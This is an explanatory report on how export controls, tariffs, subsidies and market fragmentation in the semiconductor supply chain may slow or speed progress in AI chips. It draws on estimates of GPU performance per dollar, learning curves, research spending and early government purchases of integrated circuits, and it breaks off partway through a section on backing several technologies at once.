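# Will the politics of the chip supply chain slow or speed progress in computing hardware?

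## How chips improve, how progress is measured, and how governments intervene

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electrical switches called transistors, many billions of them in the largest chips. Engineers have been making chips faster and cheaper for more than sixty years. The firms doing this work today are in a handful of countries that depend on one another. Engineers in California design an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean firms supply most of its memory.

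Governments have long taken an interest in the chip industry, but they have intervened far more since about 2018. The United States restricts who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. China restricts exports of some of the metals that chipmakers need. Both also pay firms to build chip factories within their borders, as do the European Union, Japan and South Korea.

People who follow the industry disagree about how the politics of the chip supply chain affects technical progress. Some expect progress to slow, because a divided market raises costs and leaves less money for research. Others expect rivalry between states to speed it up. Still others think politics mainly decides who gets the good chips and barely affects the pace of progress at the frontier, meaning the best hardware available anywhere.

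People disagree partly because "progress" can mean better chips, cheaper chips or more chips. A subsidised factory in a high-wage country may increase the world's supply of chips while making each chip more expensive, so whether it speeds or slows progress depends on the measure.

### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images but suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU sales above 90%. AMD is its main rival, while Google and Amazon design accelerators largely for their own data centres. None of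 these companies owns a factory for advanced chips. Their engineers lay out circuits with specialised software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and many of the companies license processor designs from Arm in Britain.

A design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. A fab needs both machines and materials. The hardest job is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other critical equipment. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the wafers. China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths.

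Fabrication is the most concentrated step. TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan (a company that makes chips designed by others), makes nearly all of the leading AI accelerators. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced fabs. SMIC, China's largest foundry, works without EUV machines. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and names it by a nominal size, such as 3 nm or 2 nm. The leading edge is the most advanced node in volume production at a given time.

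An accelerator is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three firms make almost all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. It used to be a routine, cheap final step in manufacturing. It matters more now because lithography machines can print only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's chips had grown to about that limit. In 2024, with its Blackwell generation, Nvidia began joining two large pieces of silicon so that they behave as one chip. TSMC also does much of this advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan.

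At several of these steps, a customer who loses one supplier has no alternative, and that gives governments their leverage. The Dutch government, for example, can keep EUV machines out of China by refusing ASML an export licence.

Improvement can come from any point along the chain. Smaller transistors once supplied most of it, but they now supply only part of it for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute a roughly tenfold jump in one kind of performance to two design changes. In 2016 Nvidia's chips gained circuits for working directly with 16-bit numbers, which take less space and energy than the usual 32-bit ones. In 2017 they gained "Tensor Cores", units that multiply two small grids of numbers and add a third in a single operation. The first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Designers can make such gains without a new node, so a policy that slows factories will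 not slow progress in accelerators by the same proportion.

### Four measures of progress

Node cadence is the time between one node's entry into volume production and the next one's. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm at the end of 2022 and at 2 nm at the end of 2025, so its recent gaps were two and a half to three years. The measure is simple but imprecise because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (updated in December 2026), node names no longer match the size of anything on the chip, and the industry has no common standard for assigning them.

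Performance per chip is the number of calculations a chip can do each second at its theoretical peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to them. For 16-bit arithmetic, performance doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 62% a year. Among only the best chips of each year, it doubled every 1.32 years. The speed at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory doubled only every 3.4 years. Peak performance therefore overstates the gain for jobs in which the processor mostly waits for data, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can hurt more than one would expect from peak performance.

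Performance per dollar is a chip's calculations per second divided by its price. It grows more slowly than performance per chip because chips have become more expensive. In the MIT data, launch prices rose about 15% a year, so 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, gives a higher and more recent figure of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years.

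Total computing power sold is the combined performance of all the AI chips that leave the factories in a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from 18 November 2026, suggests that this measure understates growth in the capacity to run AI agents, a growing use of the chips. That capacity rose 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity rose 2.6 times.

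These last two measures can grow at different rates. In the detailed data behind its 49% figure, Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose two and a half times over the same period. Most of the growth in computing power therefore came from higher spending, so politics could affect the quantity of computing more through budgets than through prices.

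### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the rate of hardware progress range from about 23% a year to well over 100%. Most of this variation has mundane explanations.

The highest figure is a thousandfold rise in AI performance in eight years, known as "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it compares 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip. Using fewer bits per number is a real gain for AI, but designers cannot repeat it for long because few bits are left to remove.

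Older studies, including two by Epoch AI from 2023 and 2024, give estimates at the low end. They put growth in 16-bit performance at 36% a year, compared with 62% in the MIT study, and growth in performance per dollar at 30%, compared with 41%. Epoch AI included 170 devices of many kinds, several of which few people used for AI, and tracked Tensor Cores separately from ordinary processing units. The MIT group pooled the two, reasoning that they compete for the same space on the silicon. The MIT approach looks better for a question about AI chips because it follows the hardware that most firms buy.

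Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) uses another method, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It covers 24 chips from several makers, and it counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which makes those chips look better than they are. The estimate is adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment it is 45%, close to the MIT group's unadjusted 41%, so the two sources do not really disagree.

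The 49% improvement came unevenly. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation.

### Where hardware enters AI forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long draft report in 2020 on when someone would be able to afford the computing needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, took the model apart to see what hardware does in it. The computing available for the largest training run depends on three things that multiply together:

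effective computing = (dollars spent ÷ price of one calculation) × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that gains in algorithmic efficiency would halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years, and that spending could rise to 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also assumed that the computing a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, before levelling off after a millionfold gain. According to Heim, Cotra considered this hardware forecast probably the least informed part of the model. Recent growth has been well above the forecast.

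Cotra sketched a rise of about 144-fold in hardware performance per dollar over some twenty years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from designs suited to AI, and 8 from cheaper chips, as firms spread research costs over longer production runs and competed on efficiency. The factor of 6 depends mostly on designers, but the factor of 8 depends on large volumes of fairly stable designs, so a divided market would probably reduce it.

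Slower progress in hardware would currently have a fairly small effect on AI, because most of the growth in the computing used to train models comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. So the computing each dollar buys has grown about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for a little over a fifth of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. But spending cannot grow 3.5 times a year for long, because it would soon approach the size of the whole economy. After that, most AI progress would have to come from better hardware and algorithms, and a lasting slowdown in chips would matter much more.

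### Level effects, rate effects and a yardstick

A level effect is a one-off change in the cost or quality of chips that doesn't alter the later rate of improvement. For example, if a tariff made every chip 30% more expensive and changed nothing else, buyers would get less for their money, but engineers would keep improving chips as fast as before. A rate effect is a lasting change in how fast chips improve each year. This would happen if a chipmaker lost a large market, cut its research and made smaller improvements in each new generation.

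Level effects translate neatly into lost time. If performance per dollar grows at a rate *g* a year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*. A price rise of *p* divides it by (1 + *p*). The delay is the time that growth needs to make up the loss, so (1 + *g*)^*T* = 1 + *p*, and therefore

*T* = ln(1 + *p*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

With *p* at 30% and *g* at 49%, *T* is 0.66 years, or about eight months. As long as the price rise lasts, buyers stay eight months behind where they would otherwise have been, but the gap does not grow. Even a doubling of prices would set buyers back only about 21 months.

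The answer depends on what is growing, and how fast:

| What is growing | Growth a year | Delay from a one-off 30% price rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance per dollar, as Cotra assumed in 2020 | 32% | 11 months |
| Performance per dollar, MIT estimate | 41% | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar, Epoch AI estimate | 49% | 8 months |
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 3 months |
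| Computing used in the largest training runs | 5 times | 2 months |

The last two rows assume that budgets keep growing as before, so a price rise only reduces the number of chips the same money buys.

The *p* in the formula is the rise in the price that buyers pay, which is often much smaller than the rise in a factory's costs. If making a chip accounts for a quarter of its price and the designer passes on only the extra cost, a 30% rise in manufacturing cost adds 7.5% to the price, and the delay shrinks to about two months. The formula also leaves out rate effects, which start small and keep growing. If politics cut growth in performance per dollar from 49% to 40% a year, buyers would be about two months behind after one year, too little to notice. After a little over four years they would be as far behind as if the price they pay had risen 30%, and after ten years they would be 19 months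 behind. Whether an intervention changes the growth rate at all is therefore the main thing to look for, because even a modest rate effect eventually outweighs a large level effect.

### What governments have done since 2019

The main American instrument is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence to sell a product or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that companies may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The main events, mostly from the chronology of the Congressional Research Service, are these:

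- May 2019: the bureau put Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List. In 2020 it extended the restriction to any company in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei.
- August 2022: the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises domestic fabs. The European Union adopted its own chips act in 2023.
- October 2022: the bureau restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making them, whoever the buyer. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that fell just under the limits.
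- October 2023: the bureau tightened the limits to cover those versions too. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In 2023 and 2024 Japan and the Netherlands brought in licensing rules of their own for chipmaking tools.
- December 2024: the controls grew to include HBM and more tools, and the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration never enforced it.
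- October 2025: China, which already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, announced a much wider licensing regime for minerals and related technology. A month later it agreed to suspend the new regime for a year.
- January 2026: the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips.
- November 2026: the bureau restricted remote access to AI chips and sales to five more countries.

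American policy on Nvidia's sales to China reversed more than once in this period. In April 2025 the bureau began to require a licence for the H20 and refused to grant one. In August it approved the sales in return for a 15% share of the proceeds for the government. In December President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that these changes cut the gap between the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States and the best one Nvidia could export to China from 23.6 times to 3.5 times. By then China had become reluctant to let the chips in. It set up its own approval process for imports, and in November 2026 an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter.

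The January 2026 tariff is part of the same arrangement. It exempts chips for use in the United States, so in practice it applies to chips that pass through the country on their way elsewhere. These include H200s bound for China, because the licence terms require them to be tested in an American laboratory first. American buyers pay very little of the tariff. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that US$143 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of the year with no meaningful tariff paid.

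The Congressional Research Service's chronology lists only one American action for September 2026, a postponement. The government extended until January 2027 its suspension of a rule that would apply the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule had been on hold since November 2025 as part of trade talks with China. Early in September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that a broad tariff on semiconductors was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The broad tariff was still only a plan, but it would be a much bigger step than the narrow tariff of January 2026.

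The November rule is the most substantial recent change. It followed reports that Chinese companies were renting time on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they may not import, in South-East Asian data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions in this way. It filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later.

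The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a company with its headquarters in the United States. Exporters also need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H200s, or a little over 200 of Nvidia's newer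 B300s, a tiny fraction of the largest AI data centre, which has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry used that phrase to describe the new restrictions and promised unspecified measures in response.

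### Why the effect is hard to observe

To know how these interventions have affected progress, we would need to see how chips would have improved over the same years without them. Nobody can observe that, and the usual ways of estimating it work badly here.

Comparing the years before and after the October 2022 export controls can't isolate their effect on progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and demand for AI chips surged. Computing power sold grew sixfold in 2023, and that boom could easily have hidden a substantial drag from the controls. New chips also take years to develop, so the accelerators that went on sale in 2023 and 2024 were mostly designed before the controls. Someone who measured performance per dollar from early 2023 to the middle of 2024 would have found it nearly flat and might have blamed politics, but a year later would have found it doubling.

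Comparing countries does not help much either. China can serve as a test of what happens to a country that loses access. But nearly every buyer of advanced accelerators depends on the same few firms, so there is no second frontier industry, unaffected by politics, to compare with this one.

The interventions are also hard to measure, because firms stockpile before a rule takes effect, redesign products to comply with it, and ship through other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct American exports of chipmaking tools to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. China's total imports of such tools, however, rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025. Some of the difference is sales by Japanese and Dutch firms, and some may be American equipment arriving indirectly.

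Politics can also distort measures of progress. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy American rules, offered about a third of the performance per dollar of an H100, and in late 2024 it accounted for roughly a tenth of all spending on AI chips. If that money had bought H100s, the world average for performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data would have been about 5% higher that quarter. The H20 lowered the average without making frontier chips any worse. When H20 sales collapsed in 2025, the average recovered, and that recovery appears in the data as progress.

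Statistical noise could also hide the effect of policy. The interval for growth in performance per dollar is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. If export controls and tariffs had cut that growth by five percentage points, from 49% to 44% a year, nobody could detect the change in Epoch AI's twelve quarters of data. After ten years, the slower growth would have put buyers about ten months behind, a longer delay than a 30% rise in the price of every chip would cause.

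## The argument that fragmentation slows progress

Much of the case that politics will slow progress in chips comes from the American chip industry and its allies in technology policy. Two of the main advocates are the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members earn 98% of the American industry's revenue, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. They argue that chips have improved so quickly because firms could sell to the whole world and buy from the best supplier at each step. They say export controls and drives for self-sufficiency divide that market, leaving firms with less money for research and less production experience at each factory, at a time when every further improvement takes more research than the last. Trade economists have measured some of these effects, though they do not all draw the same conclusion.

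### Research paid for by worldwide sales

Developing a new chip or machine costs the same however many customers buy it. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the SIA, reports that ASML spent $8 billion to get EUV lithography into production. ASML would have to recover $80 million of that from each machine if it sold 100, and $160 million if it could sell only 50, which is more than the $150 million that a machine cost at the time.

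The semiconductor industry as a whole spent 22% of its sales on research in 2019 and another 26% on factories and equipment. Varas and colleagues found no other industry with such high levels of both. They warned that firms shut out of China would lose the scale they need to fund this spending, which would slow innovation.

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, put numbers on the argument for ITIF. Long modelled a complete decoupling in which American chipmakers suddenly lose all their sales in China. The calculation uses figures for 2024 and is short:

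- American firms sold $318 billion of chips worldwide, half the global total.
- Chinese buyers bought $151 billion of chips, and American firms supplied 50.7% of them, or about $77 billion.
- American firms spent 17.7% of their sales on research, or $56.2 billion.
- Without China they would have sales of $241 billion. At the same 17.7%, their research would fall to $42.7 billion, a cut of 24%.

Long also ran milder versions, which are closer to current policy:

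| Scenario | Share of Chinese sales lost | Sales lost in the first year | American research afterwards | Cut in research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls on listed companies only | 10% | $7.7 billion | $54.9 billion | 2% |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | $52.9 billion | 6% |
| Considerable decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | $49.5 billion | 12% |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $42.7 billion | 24% |

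The cut to research spending shrinks in percentage terms over time. After five years of full decoupling, American firms would spend $57 billion on research instead of $72 billion, or 21% less. After ten years they would spend $78 billion instead of $95 billion, or about 17% less. The percentage falls because Long expects American sales in China to grow more slowly than American sales elsewhere, whatever governments do, so research budgets would depend less on China each year.

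Long assumes that China keeps buying as many chips as before and that other countries' firms pick up all the sales American firms lose. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion. This division is rough, though its flaws don't affect the $77 billion total. Long gave American firms the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, so in the model they sell China half its memory chips, although they make only a quarter of the world's. Long then divided the lost sales according to each country's current share of the world market, but China's government would probably steer more of the business to Chinese firms.

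A more important assumption is that Washington lets foreign firms make the sales to China that American firms lose. It did not allow this in Huawei's case. If it treated all of China the same way, many of those sales would disappear instead of moving to South Korea or Europe, and worldwide research would fall further.

Long is mainly worried about American leadership rather than the pace of progress at the frontier. In the model, foreign firms earn what American firms lose, and Long expects them to spend some of it on research and catch up. If American research fell by 24%, research worldwide could therefore fall by much less.

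### Splitting production splits learning

Chipmakers get better at making a chip by making it. Early in a chip's life as much as 90% of the output can be faulty, and with experience that share can fall below 10%. The resulting fall in cost is called a learning curve, and its usual form is

*c* = *c*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *c* is the cost of making one more chip, *c*₁ is the cost of the first, *Q* is the total number made so far, and *b* sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, this factor is 0.8, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

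Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated learning curves for seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, using quarterly sales by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. Firms do not publish the cost of making each chip, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it from prices and market shares. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience. Firms also learned from their rivals, though a rival's chip added only about 30% as much to a firm's experience as one of its own. They learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

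Suppose one firm makes two million chips in a unified market, while two firms make one million each in a divided one. If the two firms learn nothing from each other, each has half the single firm's experience, and these estimates imply that its costs are 25% higher (1 ÷ 0.8). If they learn from each other at Irwin and Klenow's rate, each has experience worth 1.3 million chips and its costs are 15% higher. If a political barrier split production and also stopped knowledge from crossing the border, it would therefore add ten percentage points more than the split alone.

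Assuming that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, buyers would fall four to seven months behind if they paid the whole increase. If manufacturing accounts for only a quarter of a chip's price, the delay would be one or two months.

The delay is also a level effect. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory helped firms substantially with the next in only two of seven cases, so each generation more or less started afresh. But *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber 1998) found that learning carried over widely between generations of a different kind of memory chip. Carry-over would make a temporary loss of production more damaging, since a firm would begin the next generation behind. It would not turn the effect of a permanent split into a rate effect, because a firm with half the output in every generation also has half the experience, and so has roughly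 the same disadvantage each time.

Memory chips from before 1992 are a poor guide to modern foundries, which make many different chips to other firms' designs. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used the prices that chip designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. They treated each country as a single producer because their data identified only the country a foundry was in. They found a learning rate of 22%, and that a producer learned about seven times as much from its own output as from the same output abroad. With these figures, splitting production evenly between two countries raises costs by 22% if knowledge flows between them at the estimated rate, and by 28% if it doesn't flow at all.

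The 22% estimate is less certain than it looks, because it fell to 4.5% when Goldberg and colleagues left out learning from abroad and from a country's other products. Their evidence for learning from abroad is mostly that latecomers such as China charged less than the pioneers from the start. They acknowledge that early subsidies could also explain China's lower prices, but latecomers in other countries show the same pattern.

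Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of this knowledge spreads through chip designers and suppliers such as ASML, who work with foundries in several countries. Firms can choose to stop sharing it, or governments can force them to. This would hurt latecomers most, because they start with no experience of their own. A pioneer such as TSMC has nobody to learn from when it begins a new node. Barriers to sharing knowledge should therefore slow China more than the leading firms.

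Cutting-edge chip development does benefit from other kinds of international exchange, though. Varas and colleagues found that 60% of the semiconductor papers American institutions published from 2010 to 2020 had co-authors abroad, most often in China. EUV lithography grew out of research in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and ASML's machines contain parts from more than 5,000 suppliers around the world.

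Who owns the second factory also matters. Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, but they cite IBM engineers who reported in 1982 that a breakthrough at one of the company's plants quickly spread to the others, including those across the Atlantic. If TSMC can spread breakthroughs the same way, it will lose less learning by building some of its fabs abroad than it would if a rival took the same production.

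### The cost of self-sufficient regions

Varas and colleagues estimated the cost of the most extreme form of fragmentation, in which every major region makes all the chips it uses, with its own design firms, software, materials, machines and factories. To meet 2019 demand, the regions would have to invest $900 billion to $1.2 trillion up front. They would then spend an extra $45 billion to $125 billion a year, and chip prices would rise by 35% to 65%.

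BCG's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) estimates that global integration has lowered prices by 25% to 40%. This is the same gap as a 35% to 65% increase under self-sufficiency, but measured from the higher price. If self-sufficiency would raise a $100 price to between $135 and $165, then integration has lowered prices by 26% to 39%.

The price estimate assumes that manufacturers pass their higher costs on to customers. They would have little choice. The industry made $126 billion in profit in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry Study Details Semiconductor Industry Globalization Problem*, and at the top of the range the extra annual cost alone would take nearly all of that. As a rough check on the price estimate, spreading the initial investment over ten years and adding the annual cost gives 32% to 59% of the industry's 2019 sales, close to the published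 range.

With performance per dollar growing 49% a year, a price rise of 35% to 65% would put buyers 9 to 15 months behind. That is a long delay in a fast-moving field, but it would happen only once, and the scenario goes far beyond anything governments have attempted. Varas and colleagues also considered a less extreme case, in which American firms have all their chips made in the United States and their production costs rise by about 15%. If manufacturing is a quarter of the price, buyers would pay about 4% more and fall about a month behind.

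In one respect the estimate for self-sufficiency is too low. Varas and colleagues assumed that firms could keep their current cost structure despite losing global scale, so the estimate leaves out lost learning and any cut in research. The low end of their range also assumes that a single company supplies each region at each step of the supply chain, and such a monopoly would have little reason to keep prices down or improve its products.

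The SIA has an interest in open markets, but it does not oppose all intervention. The same study called for $50 billion in American subsidies for domestic factories, along with narrower export controls.

### More research for the same progress

Higher prices have only a level effect, but a cut in research could have a rate effect. The evidence that chips need ever more research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple identity:

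growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues studied research productivity behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held for nearly half a century, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, rose more than 18-fold after the early 1970s. They calculated that research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, so the industry had to expand its research by about 7% a year to keep improving at the same rate.

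This is why people who fear fragmentation worry about lost sales. If lost sales lead an industry in this position to cut research, growth should soon slow.

How much progress slows depends on how far research spending falls worldwide, so the American share of that spending matters. According to Varas and colleagues, the industry spent about $90 billion on research in 2019. American firms had 49% of chip sales, and those that design chips spent 18% of their revenue on research, which comes to about $37 billion, or 41% of the total. Including American makers of chipmaking tools and design software brings the share closer to half.

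The following figures are an illustration and not a forecast. If American firms do half the world's chip research, the 24% cut in ITIF's model is a 12% cut worldwide. Suppose that growth in performance per dollar is proportional to research. Growth compounds, so the 12% comes off its logarithm:

ln(1.49) × 0.88 = 0.351, and e^0.351 = 1.42

Growth would fall from 49% a year to about 42%. After ten years, buyers would be 14 months behind, about as far as under the most expensive version of regional self-sufficiency. If the American share were 40% instead of half, growth would fall to about 43%.

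This assumes that foreign firms spend none of their new income on research. In ITIF's model, they gain $77 billion in sales. Many of them would be companies that both design and make their own chips, such as the South Korean memory makers. Such companies spent about 14% of revenue on research between 2016 and 2019. At that rate, the foreign firms would add nearly $11 billion in research spending, replacing most of the $14 billion that American firms cut. Worldwide research spending would then fall by only about 2.5%, growth would stay above 47%, and the delay after ten years would be three months.

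Long expects foreign firms to need significant time to match American designs. Until they do, some of their research would only rediscover what American engineers already know, which helps those firms catch up but does little to advance the state of the art.

Bloom and colleagues' finding also implies a limit on how long a cut would slow growth. They suggest that research gets harder because earlier research has already found the easier ideas. If so, an industry that slows down has more of the easier ideas left to find, which partly makes up for having fewer researchers. A 12% cut to a research effort that grows 7% a year sets it back by just under two years. If the effort then kept growing at 7%, chips would eventually improve as fast as before, but about two years behind. The delay would be about 11 months after ten years, instead of 14, and would keep growing for decades towards that two-year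 limit.

### From lost sales to lost research

All these figures depend on the assumption that research spending falls in proportion to sales, which is the weakest step in the argument. Long considers the assumption cautious, since firms usually cut the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue falls. That share has also been steady, averaging 18.3% from 2015 to 2024.

But a steady ratio of research spending to sales over ten years doesn't show what a sudden loss of sales would do. The two can rise together because both follow expected demand. The argument is also in some tension with itself, because if research is a fixed cost, it doesn't shrink automatically when a firm loses customers. The firm has to decide which projects to drop.

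A firm might have two possible projects, each costing $1 billion. One would earn $3 billion worldwide and the other $1.2 billion, and each would earn 24% of that in China. Without sales in China, the first would still earn about $2.3 billion and go ahead, but the second would earn only about $0.9 billion, so the firm would drop it. The effect on research therefore depends on how many projects are close to breaking even, which the average share of revenue spent on research doesn't show. The abandoned projects would also tend to be the less valuable ones, so progress might fall by less than spending.

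The model also leaves out new customers. A firm that loses a Chinese buyer while its products are scarce can sell to someone else, so its research budget may not change. By the end of 2025, buyers worldwide were spending about $60 billion a quarter on AI chips, so the $77 billion at stake in a full decoupling equaled less than four months of that spending. Lost sales are likely to reduce research most at firms that depend heavily on China, have few other buyers for the same products and have little cash to spare.

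## The argument that rivalry speeds progress

Governments that see chips as strategic will pay for things that customers and shareholders won't, and some people expect this money to speed progress more than lost trade slows it. Governments can fund research that helps the whole industry but earns too little for any one firm, and they can buy a new technology in bulk while it is still too expensive for other buyers. They can also back several technical approaches at once, and support challengers to a dominant supplier so that the supplier has to improve faster to keep its customers.

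Governments have tried all of these before, and some of the results are well documented.

### The first customers for integrated circuits

Modern chips are all integrated circuits, with many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon, but in the early 1960s few commercial buyers wanted them. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major American chipmaker, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. The space agency NASA chose them in 1962 for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a history written at the RAND Corporation, gives American sales for the years that followed:

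| Year | Government purchases ($ million) | All sales ($ million) | Government share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 312 | 37% |

The government's purchases kept growing, but its share fell because other customers arrived. The figures for government purchases up to 1964 are estimates. The trade magazine Electronics World (1965) put the military's share of 1964 sales at only 65%, perhaps partly because it left out NASA.

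Prices fell steeply. Many early circuits cost more than $100. The Apollo programme bought 200,000 at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, so the whole order cost only $4 million to $6 million. By late 1965 industrial buyers could get some simple circuits for a dollar, though these were different products and the prices are not strictly comparable. Production experience probably explains only part of the fall. Economists later found that the cost of memory chips fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in cumulative output would cut costs by 77%, less than the 96% drop from $25 to $1.

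Slomovic lists several ways government orders helped. High prices for the first units made it worthwhile for firms to enter the business, and large orders gave them experience. Agencies paid in stages, so firms had cash while they worked, and gave engineers detailed feedback. They also wanted a second supplier for each product, which spread know-how between firms.

Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without public funding, though apparently with military customers in mind. Government purchases probably brought mass production forward by some years. Even without them, private customers would probably have adopted the technology eventually, since they were buying most of the output by 1967.

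AI accelerators do not need a government customer, because private buyers already spend so much on them. The Pentagon had little influence over chipmakers once it became a minor customer. By 1977 the government was buying only 12% of American semiconductors, and chipmakers had lost interest in its special requirements. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, and had spent nearly $1 billion on it by 1988. Intel refused to take part but still developed a processor with over a million transistors. General Electric paid for its own version and was only about a year behind the Pentagon's.

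### Backing several technologies at once

In the 1950s each of the American armed services had its own plan for shrinking electronics. The Army spent $26 million on standardised "micromodules", the Navy worked on thin-film circuits, and the Air Force tried to build solid devices that would do the job of a whole circuit without separate parts. An earlier Navy project met its technical goals, but better ways of making transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended.

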